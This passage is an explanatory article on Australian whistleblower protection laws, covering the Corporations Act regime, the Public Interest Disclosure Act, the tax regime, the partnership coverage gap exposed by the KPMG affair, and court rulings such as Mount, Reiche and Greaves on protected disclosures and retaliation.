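# Whistleblower protection in Australia: the corporate and public-sector laws, their record, and their reach to AI risks

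## The laws that protect whistleblowers and whom each covers

Whistleblower protection in Australia is the body of federal, state and territory law that shields people who report wrongdoing in an organisation they work for, supply or otherwise know from within. Australia has no single whistleblower statute. Companies come mainly under Part 9.4AAA of the Corporations Act 2001 (the corporate regime), federal agencies under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 (the PID Act), tax affairs under a part of the Taxation Administration Act 1953, and state hospitals, schools and police under the law of their own state. *Protection of whistleblowers*, a chapter of a report on audit and consulting firms by the federal Parliament's joint committee on corporations and financial services, lists 17 separate statutes identified in evidence to the committee. Potential whistleblowers have to work out which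 statute applies, if any, and this often depends on who the employer is rather than on how serious the wrongdoing is.

### What a whistleblower law does

The corporate regime and the PID Act offer much the same protections. Both make it a crime to reveal who made a report, punishable by up to six months in prison, with listed exceptions such as the reporter's consent. Both also make retaliation a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. The statutory term for the harm is "detriment", which includes dismissal, demotion, harassment, psychological injury and damage to a person's reputation. A person can commit the offence even if they are wrong about who reported, as when a manager sacks the wrong employee on suspicion.

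A person who makes a protected report also has immunity. Nobody may sue, prosecute or discipline them for making it, and an employer cannot enforce a confidentiality clause against them because of it. The immunity covers only the report, so someone who took part in the wrongdoing is still liable for their part. Finally, a court can order compensation, an apology or reinstatement, and a claimant who loses does not normally pay the other side's legal costs.

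Each statute has its own rules about who may report, on what subject and to whom. A person who breaks one of those rules can lose the statute's protection entirely, even if the report is true and serious.

Five federal bodies recur in what follows:

- The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies and financial markets and receives reports under the corporate regime.
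- The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds, and also receives reports under the corporate regime.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman helps agencies and officials to use the PID Act and hears complaints about how an agency handled a report.
- The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) does the same for the intelligence agencies, and for the intelligence work of the federal police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission.
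- The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigates corruption in the federal public sector, and the PID Act protects disclosures to it.

### From 2004 to 2019

Parliament first protected company whistleblowers in 2004. According to the Australian Treasury's *Review of tax and corporate whistleblower protections in Australia* (2016), the law covered only current officers, employees and contractors who gave their names, acted in "good faith" and reported a breach of the corporations legislation. Four other statutes, one each for banks, general insurers, life insurers and superannuation funds, had similar provisions, but tax law had none. Treasury found that a number of people had taken tax matters to ASIC because they mistakenly believed the Corporations Act protected them.

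The public sector got a more coherent law. The PID Act, in force since January 2014, covers current and former federal officials, requires agencies to investigate what those officials report, and applies one set of definitions to nearly the whole federal administration. In 2014 a Senate committee examining ASIC's performance recommended a review to bring the corporate rules closer to the Act. In 2016 Parliament strengthened the separate protections for people who report misconduct in unions and employer associations, and allowed them to report anonymously.

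By then the corporate provisions had been in force for more than a decade but had rarely been used. The government's notes to a draft bill, the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Whistleblowers) Bill 2017 Exposure Draft Explanatory Materials* (2017), attributed this to the lack of a single regime and to few, if any, prosecutions for retaliation, but acknowledged that the data were limited. The joint committee went further in September 2017, concluding that protections in both sectors were largely theoretical. It made 35 recommendations, including a consolidated Whistleblower Protection Act and an independent agency to go with it.

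Parliament adopted neither of those two. It instead passed the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Enhancing Whistleblower Protections) Act 2019*, which carried out about half of the committee's recommendations and took effect on 1 July 2019. The Act rewrote Part 9.4AAA and folded the bank, insurance and superannuation provisions into it. It dropped the good-faith test and the requirement that whistleblowers give their names, and it extended protection to former staff and to relatives. The financial sector's whistleblower provisions went from five statutes to one, but the private and public sectors still had separate laws.

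The 2019 Act also created the tax regime, as Part IVD of the Taxation Administration Act. It protects a taxpayer's officers, employees, suppliers and associates, and their spouses, children and dependants. They can report to the Commissioner of Taxation and need only consider that the information may help the Commissioner do the job. A report to someone closer to the taxpayer, such as its auditor, its tax agent or a director, requires reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct or an "improper state of affairs" in the taxpayer's tax affairs.

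Parliament widened the tax whistleblower regime in 2024. Protected reports can now also go to the Tax Practitioners Board (which regulates tax agents), the Taxation Ombudsman and the charities regulator, according to The Tax Institute's *Review of Tax and Corporate Whistleblowing Frameworks in Australia* (2026). The amendments also eased the burden of proof for tax whistleblowers facing legal proceedings, who now need only show a "reasonable possibility" that they qualify for protection. The corporate regime has no equivalent rule, as the law firm Mallesons notes in *Statutory review of Australia's whistleblower laws* (2026), so the two regimes now differ even though the same Act created them.

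### State, territory and sector laws

Every state and territory has a whistleblower law for its own public sector, and some of these laws also extend to private organisations. Tasmania's dates from 2002 and Western Australia's from 2003, while the most recent is New South Wales' *Public Interest Disclosures Act 2022*. Federal statutes also protect whistleblowers in particular sectors, including aged care, disability services, unions and employer associations, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander corporations. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) reports in its submission *Review of tax and corporate whistleblowing in Australia* (2026) that Treasury counts six Commonwealth regimes beyond the corporate and tax ones, including the PID Act and the Aged Care Act 2024.

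### Why the employer's legal form matters

The federal Parliament can legislate only on subjects that the Constitution gives it. These do not include private employers in general, but section 51(xx) covers foreign corporations and "trading or financial corporations" formed in Australia. The corporate regime follows that wording. It can protect insiders of a "regulated entity", which means a company, a section 51(xx) corporation, a bank, an insurer, a superannuation entity or anything else that regulations may add. According to Mallesons, the regime does not cover partnerships, sole traders, unincorporated associations or trusts (other than superannuation funds, which the Act names).

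The best-known gap in coverage is at the large accounting firms. KPMG, Deloitte, EY and PwC are partnerships, but most of their staff work for service companies that the partnerships own or control. An employee of a service company has a link to a regulated entity. But Griffith University, the Human Rights Law Centre and Transparency International Australia pointed out to the joint committee that a partner cannot receive a protected report unless the partner is also a director or officer of the service company. A junior consultant who takes the obvious step of raising a concern with the partner running the project may therefore not have made a protected report. Kieran Pender of the Human Rights Law Centre told the committee that a whistleblower at one of these firms would need more than a law degree to know where they stood.

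The firms do not seem to oppose reform. EY recommended that Parliament extend the regime to large partnerships, and KPMG described its own whistleblower commitments as voluntary and proposed making such commitments a condition of government work. The AICD also wants protection to stop depending on legal form, but acknowledges that this raises constitutional difficulties. Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand, a professional body, asked the committee to consider whether regulations could prescribe partnerships as regulated entities. That would be quicker than a new Act, but regulations cannot extend beyond Parliament's power, so the constitutional question would remain.

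Charities and clubs may not know whether the regime applies to them. An incorporated association is a regulated entity if it counts as a trading or financial corporation, which depends on activities that can change from year to year. ASIC acknowledges in its guidance, *Whistleblower protections for not-for-profit organisations*, that the answer is not always clear, so an employee's legal protection can depend on a question that the organisation's own managers cannot answer with confidence.

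Legal form matters much less under the other two federal laws. The tax regime applies to partnerships because Parliament has a separate power over taxation. The PID Act can cover people who work on a federal contract whether their firm is a company, a partnership or one person. Oddly, federal law can therefore protect a direct employee of a consulting partnership for reporting that the firm evaded tax or overcharged a government department, but probably not for reporting that it cheated a private client in a matter unconnected with tax.

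### Four people in the patchwork

A bank employee has the simplest position. The bank is a regulated entity, and the employee can report under the corporate regime to a director or senior manager, the bank's auditor, ASIC or APRA, even after leaving. If the matter concerns the bank's own tax, the tax regime also applies. However, an employee who discovers price-fixing might go to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition law, and Mallesons notes that the Corporations Act would not protect that report. The Act allows the government to add to the list of regulators that can receive protected reports, but as of June 2026 it had added none.

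The PID Act covers an officer of the Australian Taxation Office who reports misconduct within the office, because the officer is a federal public official. The tax regime exists for people with inside knowledge of a taxpayer. Richard Boyle, the tax officer whose prosecution became the leading Australian case on immunity, therefore relied on the PID Act.

The state employs nurses in New South Wales public hospitals, so the relevant law for them is the New South Wales Act, not the federal Act of the same name. If one of these nurses moves to a private hospital that a company runs and sees the same unsafe practice there, the corporate regime applies, with different recipients for disclosures and different tests. If the company also delivers services for the state health system, both laws may apply. In a company's nursing home, the aged care law applies in addition to the corporate one.

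The fourth person works for a company with a contract to supply a federal department. This employee can be an "eligible whistleblower" under the corporate regime because the employer is a company. The employee can also be a "public official" under the PID Act, which includes a contractor's staff who provide services for the purposes of a Commonwealth contract. A colleague who serves only private clients is an eligible whistleblower but not a public official.

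Both laws may protect a report that the company has been overcharging the department, but the corporate regime is unlikely to protect a report of the department's own wrongdoing, because it concerns misconduct in relation to the regulated entity or a related company. The two laws also recognise different recipients. According to the submission by Griffith University and its partners, the PID Act protects a contractor's employee who reports to the responsible agency or to an independent body such as the Ombudsman, but not one who reports only within the firm. The corporate regime protects a report to a senior manager of the company, but does not list the department as a recipient.

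### Overlaps and gaps

Employers complain most about the overlaps. The joint committee heard about a workshop at which more than half of the participants said their organisations had to comply with four or more sets of whistleblowing laws. One participant feared having to run three separate investigations into a single report. Overlap can help the person reporting, since two laws can give two chances of protection. But it also creates uncertainty, and the Governance Institute of Australia told the committee that needing legal advice before speaking up is itself a strong deterrent. A quick fix looks unlikely, because although the statutory review that Treasury opened in June 2026 may consider how the corporate and tax regimes interact with the others, its *Terms of Reference* exclude the public-sector laws and the other private-sector regimes themselves.

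Gaps in coverage do more damage, because a person who falls into one may have no federal whistleblower protection. The Tax Institute gives the example of tax practitioners, who are legally required to report certain misconduct by other practitioners. A practitioner who reports a partner in the same firm can qualify for protection as that partner's associate. One who reports a stranger has the same duty to report but usually does not qualify, because they have none of the relationships the law lists.

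As it stood in August 2023, the PID Act excluded judges, members of royal commissions, members of parliament and their staff employed under the Members of Parliament (Staff) Act. If someone else who is not a public official has relevant information, an agency's authorised officer, who receives disclosures there, can decide to treat them as if they had been one all along. If the person asks for this and the officer refuses, the officer must give reasons. The officer cannot do this for the excluded groups.

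## Which reports about companies are protected

Section 1317AA of the Corporations Act sets the conditions for a protected report about a company. The person reporting must be an eligible whistleblower in relation to a regulated entity. They must report to an eligible recipient, ASIC or APRA, and have reasonable grounds to suspect that their information concerns a disclosable matter.

Anyone who tells a lawyer about a matter to get advice on how the whistleblower provisions work is protected, even if they turn out not to be an eligible whistleblower or the matter is not disclosable. Someone unsure whether they meet the conditions can therefore safely ask a lawyer.

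### The person and their grounds

Eligible whistleblowers include a regulated entity's officers and employees, its suppliers and their staff, its "associates", and the relatives and dependants of these people. Former employees and former suppliers also qualify. Few cases are decided on this condition, since most claimants have worked for the company they reported.

Whether volunteers are protected is a harder question. In *Greaves v Ice Skating Australia Limited*, Justice Neskovcin (2026) considered a claim by Christopher Greaves, the treasurer of a Melbourne skating club. In June 2025 he had emailed the sport's national body, which is a company, to complain that the club was letting people compete without the membership that gave them insurance. He had never been on the national body's staff, but he had helped organise a national championship that it controlled and the state association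 ran. The company asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial. The judge ruled that Greaves could not be an "associate", which here means little more than a director or secretary of the company or a related company. But the Act also covers an individual who supplies services "whether paid or unpaid", and the judge thought it conceivable that a volunteer at a national championship supplies them to the national body, so that question went to trial. Work he did after sending the emails could not count, because a person must already be eligible when they report.

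The AICD wants the definition widened to include unpaid workers. The existing definition already covers some of them, so an amendment would mainly help by removing doubts like the one in Greaves's case.

In the same judgment, Justice Neskovcin stated that Part 9.4AAA does not apply to the skating club or the state association, both incorporated associations in Victoria, and cited a Victorian law that excludes such bodies from it. On that view, a Victorian association may be excluded even if it trades enough to be a trading corporation. The judgment deals with the point in one sentence, so it is weak authority, but a club employee in Victoria cannot be sure that the corporate regime protects them.

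The 2019 Act replaced the good-faith test with one of reasonable grounds, so motive no longer matters. An employee who reports fraud to get back at a manager has the same protection as one who reports it out of conscience. In *Mount v Dover Castle Metals Pty Ltd* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia said that the person must actually suspect wrongdoing, and that the facts they knew at the time must be enough to make a reasonable person suspect it. Facts they did not know at the time are irrelevant. The person does not need to have proof or to set out the grounds in the report, and is still protected if a reasonable suspicion turns out to be wrong.

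An anonymous report qualifies for protection on the same conditions, but a person who later relies on the immunity will have to show that they made the report.

### The disclosable matters

The Act protects information about any of the following:

- **Misconduct** in relation to the regulated entity or a related company. The Act defines this to include fraud, negligence, default, breach of trust and breach of duty.
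- **An improper state of affairs or circumstances** in relation to either of them. The Act does not define this phrase.
- **Breaches of listed financial laws.** These are the Corporations Act, the ASIC Act and seven other statutes, which deal with banking, the accountability of financial executives, financial data, general insurance, life insurance, consumer credit and superannuation.
- **Offences against any other Commonwealth law** that carry a possible prison term of 12 months or more.
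- **Conduct that represents a danger to the public or the financial system.**

Regulations can add to the list. For breaches, offences and dangers, the information must indicate that the entity, a related company, or an officer or employee of either "has engaged in" the conduct. Misconduct and improper states of affairs need only be "in relation to" the entity, and the Act does not specify who must be responsible. A bus company's lack of a system for checking brakes, for example, is more naturally described as a state of affairs than as anyone's conduct.

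The list doesn't include state offences, or breaches punishable only by a fine under most Commonwealth laws outside finance. A report about one of these is protected only if it falls under misconduct, improper state of affairs or danger, which is one reason the breadth of those terms matters so much.

The courts have paid little attention to what counts as a danger. The government's explanatory memorandum to the 2019 reforms, which both of the leading 2025 judgments quote, says the term covers conduct posing "significant risk to public safety" or to the stability of the financial system, even if the conduct is lawful. Nobody has settled how likely or imminent the harm must be. In *Greaves*, the judge thought it no exaggeration to suggest that a failure of insurance oversight in a national sport represents a danger to the public. That would be a low bar, but the judge was deciding only whether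 the claim should go to trial.

### What passed and what failed at Dover Castle

*Mount* shows how closely a court may examine individual messages. In March 2021 Dover Castle Metals, which ran a mine in north Queensland, made Ryan Mount its acting chief executive. He had already seen several hazards on a visit to the mine. Within days he was in dispute with Matthew Haindl, the director in charge of the site, and the company dismissed Mount three weeks into his one-year contract. Mount claimed that a long series of his communications qualified for protection, but Justice Katzmann accepted two of them.

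| Communication | Did it qualify? | The judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emails asking Haindl for a safety incident report | No | A request for information does not disclose any |
| First "whistleblower report", to two directors | Yes, though not every allegation in it | Mount had reasonable grounds for most of the safety concerns and at least one allegation against a director |
| Orders to limit work at the mine, and an email asking directors to step in | No | These were directions and requests for help |
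| Second "whistleblower report", to the same directors and an outside adviser | Yes, as far as the directors were concerned | The adviser was not an eligible recipient |
| Remarks at a board meeting about costs and a missing feasibility study | No | They did not disclose information |
| Emails complaining that Haindl had ignored his instructions | No | They raised a personal work-related grievance |
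| A later email warning that he might have to go to the state mining safety regulator | Irrelevant | The company had already decided to dismiss him |

Justice Katzmann took the allegations in the first report one at a time. The company's former accountants had told Mount that a director was demanding a transfer of someone else's shares without that person's consent, and this gave him reasonable grounds. His claim that the same director took secret commissions failed. Mount may have believed it, but the company's own books recorded the payments, so there was no factual basis for calling them secret. (Mallesons, in an article on the boundaries of protected disclosures, lists the secret commissions among the matters that qualified, but the judgment does not support that.)

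Most of Mount's safety concerns met the legal test. He had seen open, unfenced mine shafts and found no sign of a working safety management system. He had also learned that the company kept guns at a camp where workers drank. When he asked Haindl about rules for handling them, Haindl said there were no real rules, but that "no one has been shot". The judge found it reasonable to suspect that the company's conduct was "irregular and therefore improper".

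The Act does not define "improper state of affairs", so Justice Katzmann used the dictionary to give the words their ordinary meaning, in which "improper" extends to what is abnormal, irregular, incorrect or wrong. The company accepted that the word was broad.

The court was stricter about the form of a communication than about its subject. The judge classed the email asking directors to step in as a request for help, even though it told them that unauthorised work appeared to be going on at the mine, which looks like information. This part of the ruling may not carry much weight, since Mount's lawyers seemed to accept by the end of the trial that only the two reports counted. Even so, a worried employee would be wise to state what they know before asking anyone to act.

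### Have the courts narrowed "improper state of affairs"?

A week after *Mount*, another judge of the Federal Court of Australia read the phrase more cautiously in *Reiche v Neometals Ltd (No 2)* (2025). Reiche was head of recycling at Neometals, a listed company with an equal say in running a German battery-recycling venture. He said he had told directors that a supplier had copied another firm's filters, that a manager of the venture had a conflict of interest, that its contracts favoured the other partner, and that someone had forged a signature on a document for Mercedes-Benz. Neometals made him redundant. He lost his case because the company proved that his reports were not a reason for the redundancy. The Full Federal Court has since ruled on the state of mind that such claims require.

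Justice Feutrill agreed with Justice Katzmann's observations about ordinary meaning but also considered the context. The Act names ASIC and APRA as the outside bodies to receive reports, lists breaches, offences and dangers that in his view concern the work of Commonwealth authorities, and leaves out private grievances. He took this to indicate that Parliament had in mind information relevant to the "regulatory functions" of ASIC, APRA or another Commonwealth authority.

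Mallesons' *Clarifying the boundaries of protected whistleblower disclosures* suggests that recent cases tend to narrow the phrase towards the governance and financial matters that ASIC and APRA oversee, though it leaves room for other kinds of conduct. It also cites *Jackson v Heart Research Institute* (2025), in which the court combined the two judges' explanations and accepted that misallocating discretionary research funding over several years could qualify. The Federal Court of Australia's *Williams v Natural Solar Pty Ltd (Urgent Reinstatement Application)* (2025) comes closest to rejecting a claim under the narrower approach. The claimant had complained about delayed accounts and an unpaid price for shares. At an early stage of the case, the judge thought these complaints were more a contract dispute between the parties than a matter for a regulator, but accepted that manipulated accounts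 could be a regulatory matter on other facts.

The phrase is not limited to breaches of the law. Justice Feutrill said expressly that the information need not indicate one. It is less clear whether the information must interest a regulator, but the wording of the Act suggests it need not. Subsection (4) covers misconduct and improper states of affairs, and the subsection that lists breaches, offences and dangers opens with the words "Without limiting subsection (4)". Misconduct includes negligence and default, and plenty of negligence is of no concern to ASIC. The test in the grievance exclusion is whether the information has significant implications for the company, not whether a regulator would want it. That exclusion would be largely unnecessary if the Act already left out everything of no use to regulators.

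*Mount* is also hard to reconcile with the narrower reading, because unfenced shafts in Queensland are a matter for the state's mining safety regulator, which is not a Commonwealth authority. It is unclear which authorities Justice Feutrill meant by "another Commonwealth authority". If he meant any federal regulator, his test excludes little. If he meant only an authority that regulations have added to the list of recipients, only matters that concern ASIC or APRA would count, because the government has added no others.

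Justice Feutrill said that he did not need to reach a definitive view. He made a narrower point about employers. If information has no obvious bearing on a regulator's work, a manager who punishes the person holding it may plausibly not have realised that the law would protect a report. That affects whether a retaliation claim succeeds but does not settle what the phrase means.

In *Greaves*, the next case to raise the argument, the company submitted that an "improper state of affairs" must raise an integrity or systemic issue, or have a significant impact on the entity, and must also be something that would assist the regulator. Justice Neskovcin declined to define the phrase's limits. She found that the skating complaint might satisfy the test anyway, because ASIC could well be interested in a national body that failed to oversee its insurance.

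The wording of the law better supports the broad reading, but no appeal court has endorsed it. Protection is least certain for people who report something lawful, local and of no obvious interest to a federal regulator. A person who can point to a breach, a danger or a failure of the company's systems has a much stronger claim to protection.

Companies tend to worry instead that too many reports are protected. According to Mallesons, many treat doubtful reports as protected because the boundary is unclear. ASIC encourages this with guidance that the phrase may cover business practices that could harm consumers. The AICD argues that such breadth creates uncertainty and distracts companies from serious wrongdoing, and wants a review of the "materiality threshold". Such a threshold would reduce the work of handling reports, but whistleblowers would have to judge how serious a problem is before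 reporting it, often when they have seen only part of it.

### Complaints about one's own job

Section 1317AADA excludes a report "to the extent that" it concerns a personal work-related grievance, which is a complaint about the reporter's own employment that has implications for them personally. The Act's examples include a conflict with a colleague and a decision about promotion, conditions or discipline.

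A complaint about the reporter's own job is still protected if it has significant implications for the company beyond the reporter, or if it concerns a listed breach, a Commonwealth offence of the required seriousness, or a danger to the public or the financial system. Ordinary misconduct is not enough on its own, so a complaint that a manager broke the company's own rules in passing over the reporter for a job would also need to have those wider implications. The exclusion does not apply to allegations that someone has harmed or threatened the reporter because of a protected report.

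Suppose an engineer at a lift maintenance company writes to a director with four complaints about her manager. He shouts at her, he denied her a promotion, he promotes the people who sign safety certificates for lifts that nobody has inspected, and he threatened to cut her hours if she told anyone.

The shouting is probably just a grievance. The part of the letter about false certificates qualifies because it does not concern her employment and suggests both misconduct and a danger to the public. The threat also qualifies, as an allegation of retaliation. A lost promotion, on its own, is one of the Act's examples of a grievance. But if she lost it because she would not sign false certificates, she should say so in the letter. The decision would then show that the company rewards unsafe work, which has significant implications for the company beyond her own career.

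Mount's emails about Haindl's insubordination came with a document headed "Health & Safety – a quick review", which raised concerns about safety measures at the mine. Justice Katzmann nevertheless found the email with the attachment "essentially an interpersonal complaint", and observed that Mount had not argued that its contents had significant implications for the company. Mallesons wonders whether the result would have been different if he had. It might well have been, since similar safety concerns qualified for protection when he put them in a document he called a whistleblower report.

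The exclusion began in the public sector. A 2016 review of the PID Act by Philip Moss recommended excluding employment grievances unless they were systemic or concerned reprisals, so that the Act could focus on fraud and corruption. The joint committee accepted the aim in 2017, but noted that nobody had clear figures on how many reports were personal complaints. It also worried about reprisals, since employers are most likely to retaliate through a person's job. Research that Treasury cites in its 2026 consultation paper suggests that many reports mix integrity problems with workplace ones, as Mallesons notes. An employer who classifies each report as only one or the other will therefore often be wrong.

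Bullying is the most common borderline case. In *Dunn v Broadspectrum* (2021), the South Australian Employment Tribunal held that an allegation of bullying against numerous employees went beyond a personal grievance. The ruling came at a preliminary stage, in a dispute about blacking out a document, and Mallesons cautions against relying on it. The firm expects the exclusion to usually cover a complaint about the treatment of one person, but sees exceptions where the alleged bully is senior or the company's controls have failed. It also reports that more of its clients are writing policies that send bullying complaints elsewhere. But a policy cannot take away a statutory right, so a company that follows its own policy may still break the law.

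### Who can receive a report

Inside a company, the eligible recipients are its officers and senior managers, those of related companies, its auditors and actuaries, and anyone the company has authorised to take reports, such as a hotline provider. An ordinary supervisor, whom many employees would tell first, is eligible only if the company has authorised them. Outside the company, the eligible recipients are ASIC, APRA and lawyers consulted for advice. According to Mallesons' *Whistleblower protections at an inflection point*, courts have refused protection for reports to an employer's clients and other third parties. Separate, much stricter rules apply to reports to journalists and members of parliament.

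Even without a formal title, a person is an officer under the Act if they take part in decisions affecting a substantial part of the business, or if the directors are accustomed to following their wishes. At Dover Castle, Mount copied the second report to Stewart, a shareholder who opened board meetings, prepared agendas and took minutes, and hoped to become a director. Justice Katzmann found that Stewart met neither test and was not an eligible recipient.

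The company then argued that copying in an ineligible person destroyed the protection for the whole report. Justice Katzmann called that reading "perverse", since an employer could then sack someone for reporting misconduct merely because they had blind-copied an outsider. The report was still protected as a disclosure to the directors, but not as a disclosure to Stewart. A company may therefore be able to discipline a person for sending confidential material to an ineligible recipient. The judge also left open whether a person who does this gives up the right to have their identity kept secret.

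A director who receives a report cannot simply pass it to whoever is best placed to investigate, because of the ban on revealing the reporter's identity. The Act allows the recipient to share other details when this is reasonably necessary for an investigation, provided that they take all reasonable steps to avoid identifying the reporter. Avoiding identification may be impossible in a company with a dozen staff. The AICD wants a power to refer reports to a responsible person within the company, with safeguards that could include telling the reporter.

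### More regulators, or no wrong door

The government had not used its power to add regulators to the list by mid-2026. This gap affects reports of crime as well as price-fixing. The confidentiality rules allow a company to give a whistleblower's name to the Australian Federal Police, but the regime does not protect a whistleblower who goes directly to the police.

The AICD supports adding the competition regulator and law enforcement agencies to the list of bodies that can receive protected reports. Its members would have to answer to these bodies, so its support suggests the idea is not especially controversial in principle. The practical objection is that each new recipient needs staff and procedures for handling protected reports, and whistleblowers would still have to choose the right recipient. As an alternative, the AICD suggests paying ASIC to act as a clearing house that would pass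 each report to the appropriate regulator.

The Human Rights Law Centre proposes a "no wrong door" rule, under which a person who reports to the wrong agency would keep their protection. The AICD supports the intent. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, also recommends this approach where wrongdoing falls under several regulators, according to Brownlee (2026), in *Complexity of frameworks creating challenges for whistleblowers, says Law Council*. The council would prefer one statute and one agency to receive all disclosures but accepts that this would be expensive.

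Protecting reports sent to the wrong recipient by mistake looks like the easiest of these reforms, and it helps people without a lawyer, who most need help. But if a misdirected report were protected, the agency that received it would have to keep the person's identity secret, and could not forward the name to most other regulators without consent. Parliament would therefore also need to permit that transfer. A rule limited to government agencies would not help someone who reported to the wrong person inside their own firm, which is a particular danger in a partnership.

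### KPMG and the partnership gap

On 24 March 2026 Senator Deborah O'Neill, who chairs the joint committee, told the Senate about allegations from a KPMG whistleblower. The Department of Finance's *KPMG Whistleblower allegations* (2026) summarises them as failures of audit independence, misuse of confidential information, integrity problems in tenders, and poor governance, in matters involving companies such as Westpac, Telstra and Macquarie Bank. According to Bloomberg Tax's *KPMG Australia Rebuffs Senator's Professional Malfeasance Claims* (2026), KPMG's chair and chief executive replied that "exhaustive and robust" inquiries, some with outside lawyers, had substantiated none of the claims.

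Two months later, KPMG Australia conceded in *Investigation into whistleblower allegations* (2026) that its first internal investigation had lacked rigour and that its treatment of the whistleblower had been inadequate. The outside law firm that reviewed that investigation had supported it. In June KPMG Australia (2026) announced leadership changes and an independent review of how it had handled the matter.

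The whistleblower was a former employee. Suppose they had worked for a service company, as most staff at the big accounting firms do, and so were an eligible whistleblower in relation to it. Their information would still have to concern that company or a related body corporate, and a partnership is not a body corporate. The report would qualify if another employee of the service company had broken one of the listed laws, but if a partner had done so, it would clearly qualify under that heading only if the partner was also an officer or employee of the service company.

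The whistleblower could argue that misconduct by the partners is still misconduct "in relation to" the company that supplies their staff. In *Reiche*, Justice Feutrill remarked that information may not obviously relate to a regulated entity when it concerns another company that the entity does not control, and a service company does not control the partners who own it. In *Greaves*, however, a small club's failings could arguably relate to the national body because the national body's rules and insurance governed the competition. A court could reason similarly about an audit that a service company's employees carry out. Neither judge had to decide the point, so an employee deciding whether to report a partner cannot be confident that the argument would succeed.

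Reporting to ASIC would avoid the risk of telling a partner who is not an eligible recipient, but the information must still concern a regulated entity.

Employees of an audit firm may also be protected through the firm's clients. A supplier's employees are eligible whistleblowers in relation to the company it supplies, and an audit firm supplies services to the companies it audits. An auditor's misuse of a client's secrets is arguably misconduct "in relation to" the client, even though the client has done nothing wrong. If so, a report to ASIC would qualify for protection. This argument is untested, and it would cover only part of what the KPMG whistleblower alleged. It would offer little protection to someone reporting how the partnership governs itself.

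In ASIC's opening remarks at a hearing on 19 June, Sarah Court called the protections "deficient" and said they must clearly cover people who report on partnerships such as KPMG (*Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services, Ethics and Accountability*, 2026). Court also described ASIC's powers over audit firms as extremely limited, because it can investigate individual registered auditors but not the firm. ASIC had opened two formal investigations of KPMG auditors, over information belonging to Lendlease and Optus. Accounting Times' *PJC inquiry urges PM to take urgent action on whistleblower protection issues* (2026) reports that the joint committee wrote to the Prime Minister in July that existing laws had been inadequate to protect the whistleblower, who had gone to O'Neill as a last resort.

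The affair makes a strong case for covering partnerships, but the gap in the law does not explain everything that went wrong. Accounting Times' *KPMG's HR response under scrutiny at whistleblower inquiry* (2026) reports that the former head of KPMG's audit practice told the hearing he went straight to human resources when he learned of the complaint. An allegation about audit integrity was therefore first handled as a staff problem, which could just as easily happen in a company. The corporate regime can punish retaliation and breaches of confidence, and it requires public companies to have a policy explaining how they will investigate protected reports, but having a policy does not make an investigation rigorous.

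One accounting body has proposed requiring partnerships with more than 400 partners to incorporate, which would make them regulated entities and avoid the constitutional obstacle to covering partnerships, according to Accountants Daily's *Whistleblower protections need 'rethink' with greater incentives, support*. The regime would then clearly cover the biggest firms. But they would have to change their whole legal structure, a much larger reform than whistleblower protection alone could justify, and the change would leave out smaller partnerships whose staff have the same problem. In its consultation paper, Treasury asks which types of entity the regime should cover. Submissions closed on 29 July 2026, and Treasury's consultation page (2026) still showed no outcome in early December.

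## Retaliation against company whistleblowers: proof and remedies

A whistleblower can meet every condition in section 1317AA and still suffer retaliation from their employer. The Corporations Act works mostly after the event, by letting the whistleblower claim compensation from whoever harmed them and by exposing the wrongdoer to fines and prison. A claim depends heavily on what the responsible manager was thinking at the time. Outsiders can rarely know this, so it matters a good deal which side has to prove it.

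### Harm, belief and reason

Detriment under section 1317ADA includes dismissal, harassment, a change of duties to the employee's disadvantage, discrimination between one employee and others, and damage to a person's property, business or finances. The list is open-ended. It does not mention a lost promotion, but that could count as financial damage or discrimination. Under ASIC's guidance, detriment does not include reasonable steps to protect a whistleblower, such as moving them away from the colleagues they reported, or the ordinary management of poor work. The Act itself has no such exception, so a court would still ask why the manager acted.

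Under section 1317AD, a court can grant a remedy if three things are true:

1. Someone caused detriment to a person, or threatened to.
2. At the time, they believed or suspected that this person or anyone else had made a protected report, might have made one, proposed to make one or could make one.
3. That belief or suspicion was the reason for the harm, or part of the reason.

Because the belief can be about "any other person", an employer who punishes a woman for her husband's report may have to compensate her. The words "could make" also cover people who have reported nothing. Justice Feutrill, the trial judge in *Reiche v Neometals*, held that no protected report need exist, because a manager may threaten an employee to prevent one. An accountant who finds duplicate invoices could therefore claim before she has told anyone, if her manager warns that she will lose her job for talking about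 them.

Claimants had a much harder task before 2019. According to the explanatory memorandum to the reforms, quoted in *Reiche v Neometals Ltd* (Snaden, Raper and Neskovcin, 2026), a claimant arguably had to prove the crime of victimisation beyond reasonable doubt to get any compensation. Under the old law, the retaliator also had to know about the report, not just suspect it.

Now the claimant need only point to evidence that suggests a "reasonable possibility" of the first element, the harm or the threat. A dismissal letter is usually enough. The employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the claim fails, normally by showing that the people responsible had no such belief or that it played no part in what they did. In practice the employer calls those people to give evidence, and the claimant must then find evidence to contradict them.

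A claim can fail at the first step. Christian Reiche alleged that an executive at Neometals had bullied him, including by cutting him out of emails and telling his staff to bypass him. The Federal Court of Australia found that his evidence did not suggest even a reasonable possibility of harm in the form of bullying. It also found that refusing his claim for 1,118 hours of time off in lieu was not a detriment in the circumstances.

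### The redundancy at Neometals

Reiche's case was the first under the 2019 provisions to produce a Full Federal Court ruling, according to *Full Federal Court confirms threshold for whistleblower victimisation claims* (Lyras and Bartlett, 2026). He joined Neometals in October 2023 and represented it on the management board of the German recycling venture. He raised concerns about the venture's governance and contracts at two Neometals board meetings in February and March 2024. In April he spoke to the chief executive, Christopher Reed, about the copied filters, and to Reed and the chair, Steven Cole, about the signature he believed was forged. Reiche had hired a handwriting expert to examine it. Reed investigated, and the trial judge later accepted that Reiche's predecessor had signed the document or authorised the signature.

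In a letter handed to the company's general counsel on 9 July 2024, Reiche repeated these concerns and described the letter as a disclosure under Part 9.4AAA. The same day, the general counsel gave it to the chief financial officer, Christopher Kelsall, and the two promised an independent investigation if Reiche supplied enough information. Kelsall asked the personnel manager, Amanda Di Virgilio, how to handle a whistleblower report, but did not tell her who had written it or what was in it. By late July she had guessed that the report came from Reiche, though she thought it was only about the signature.

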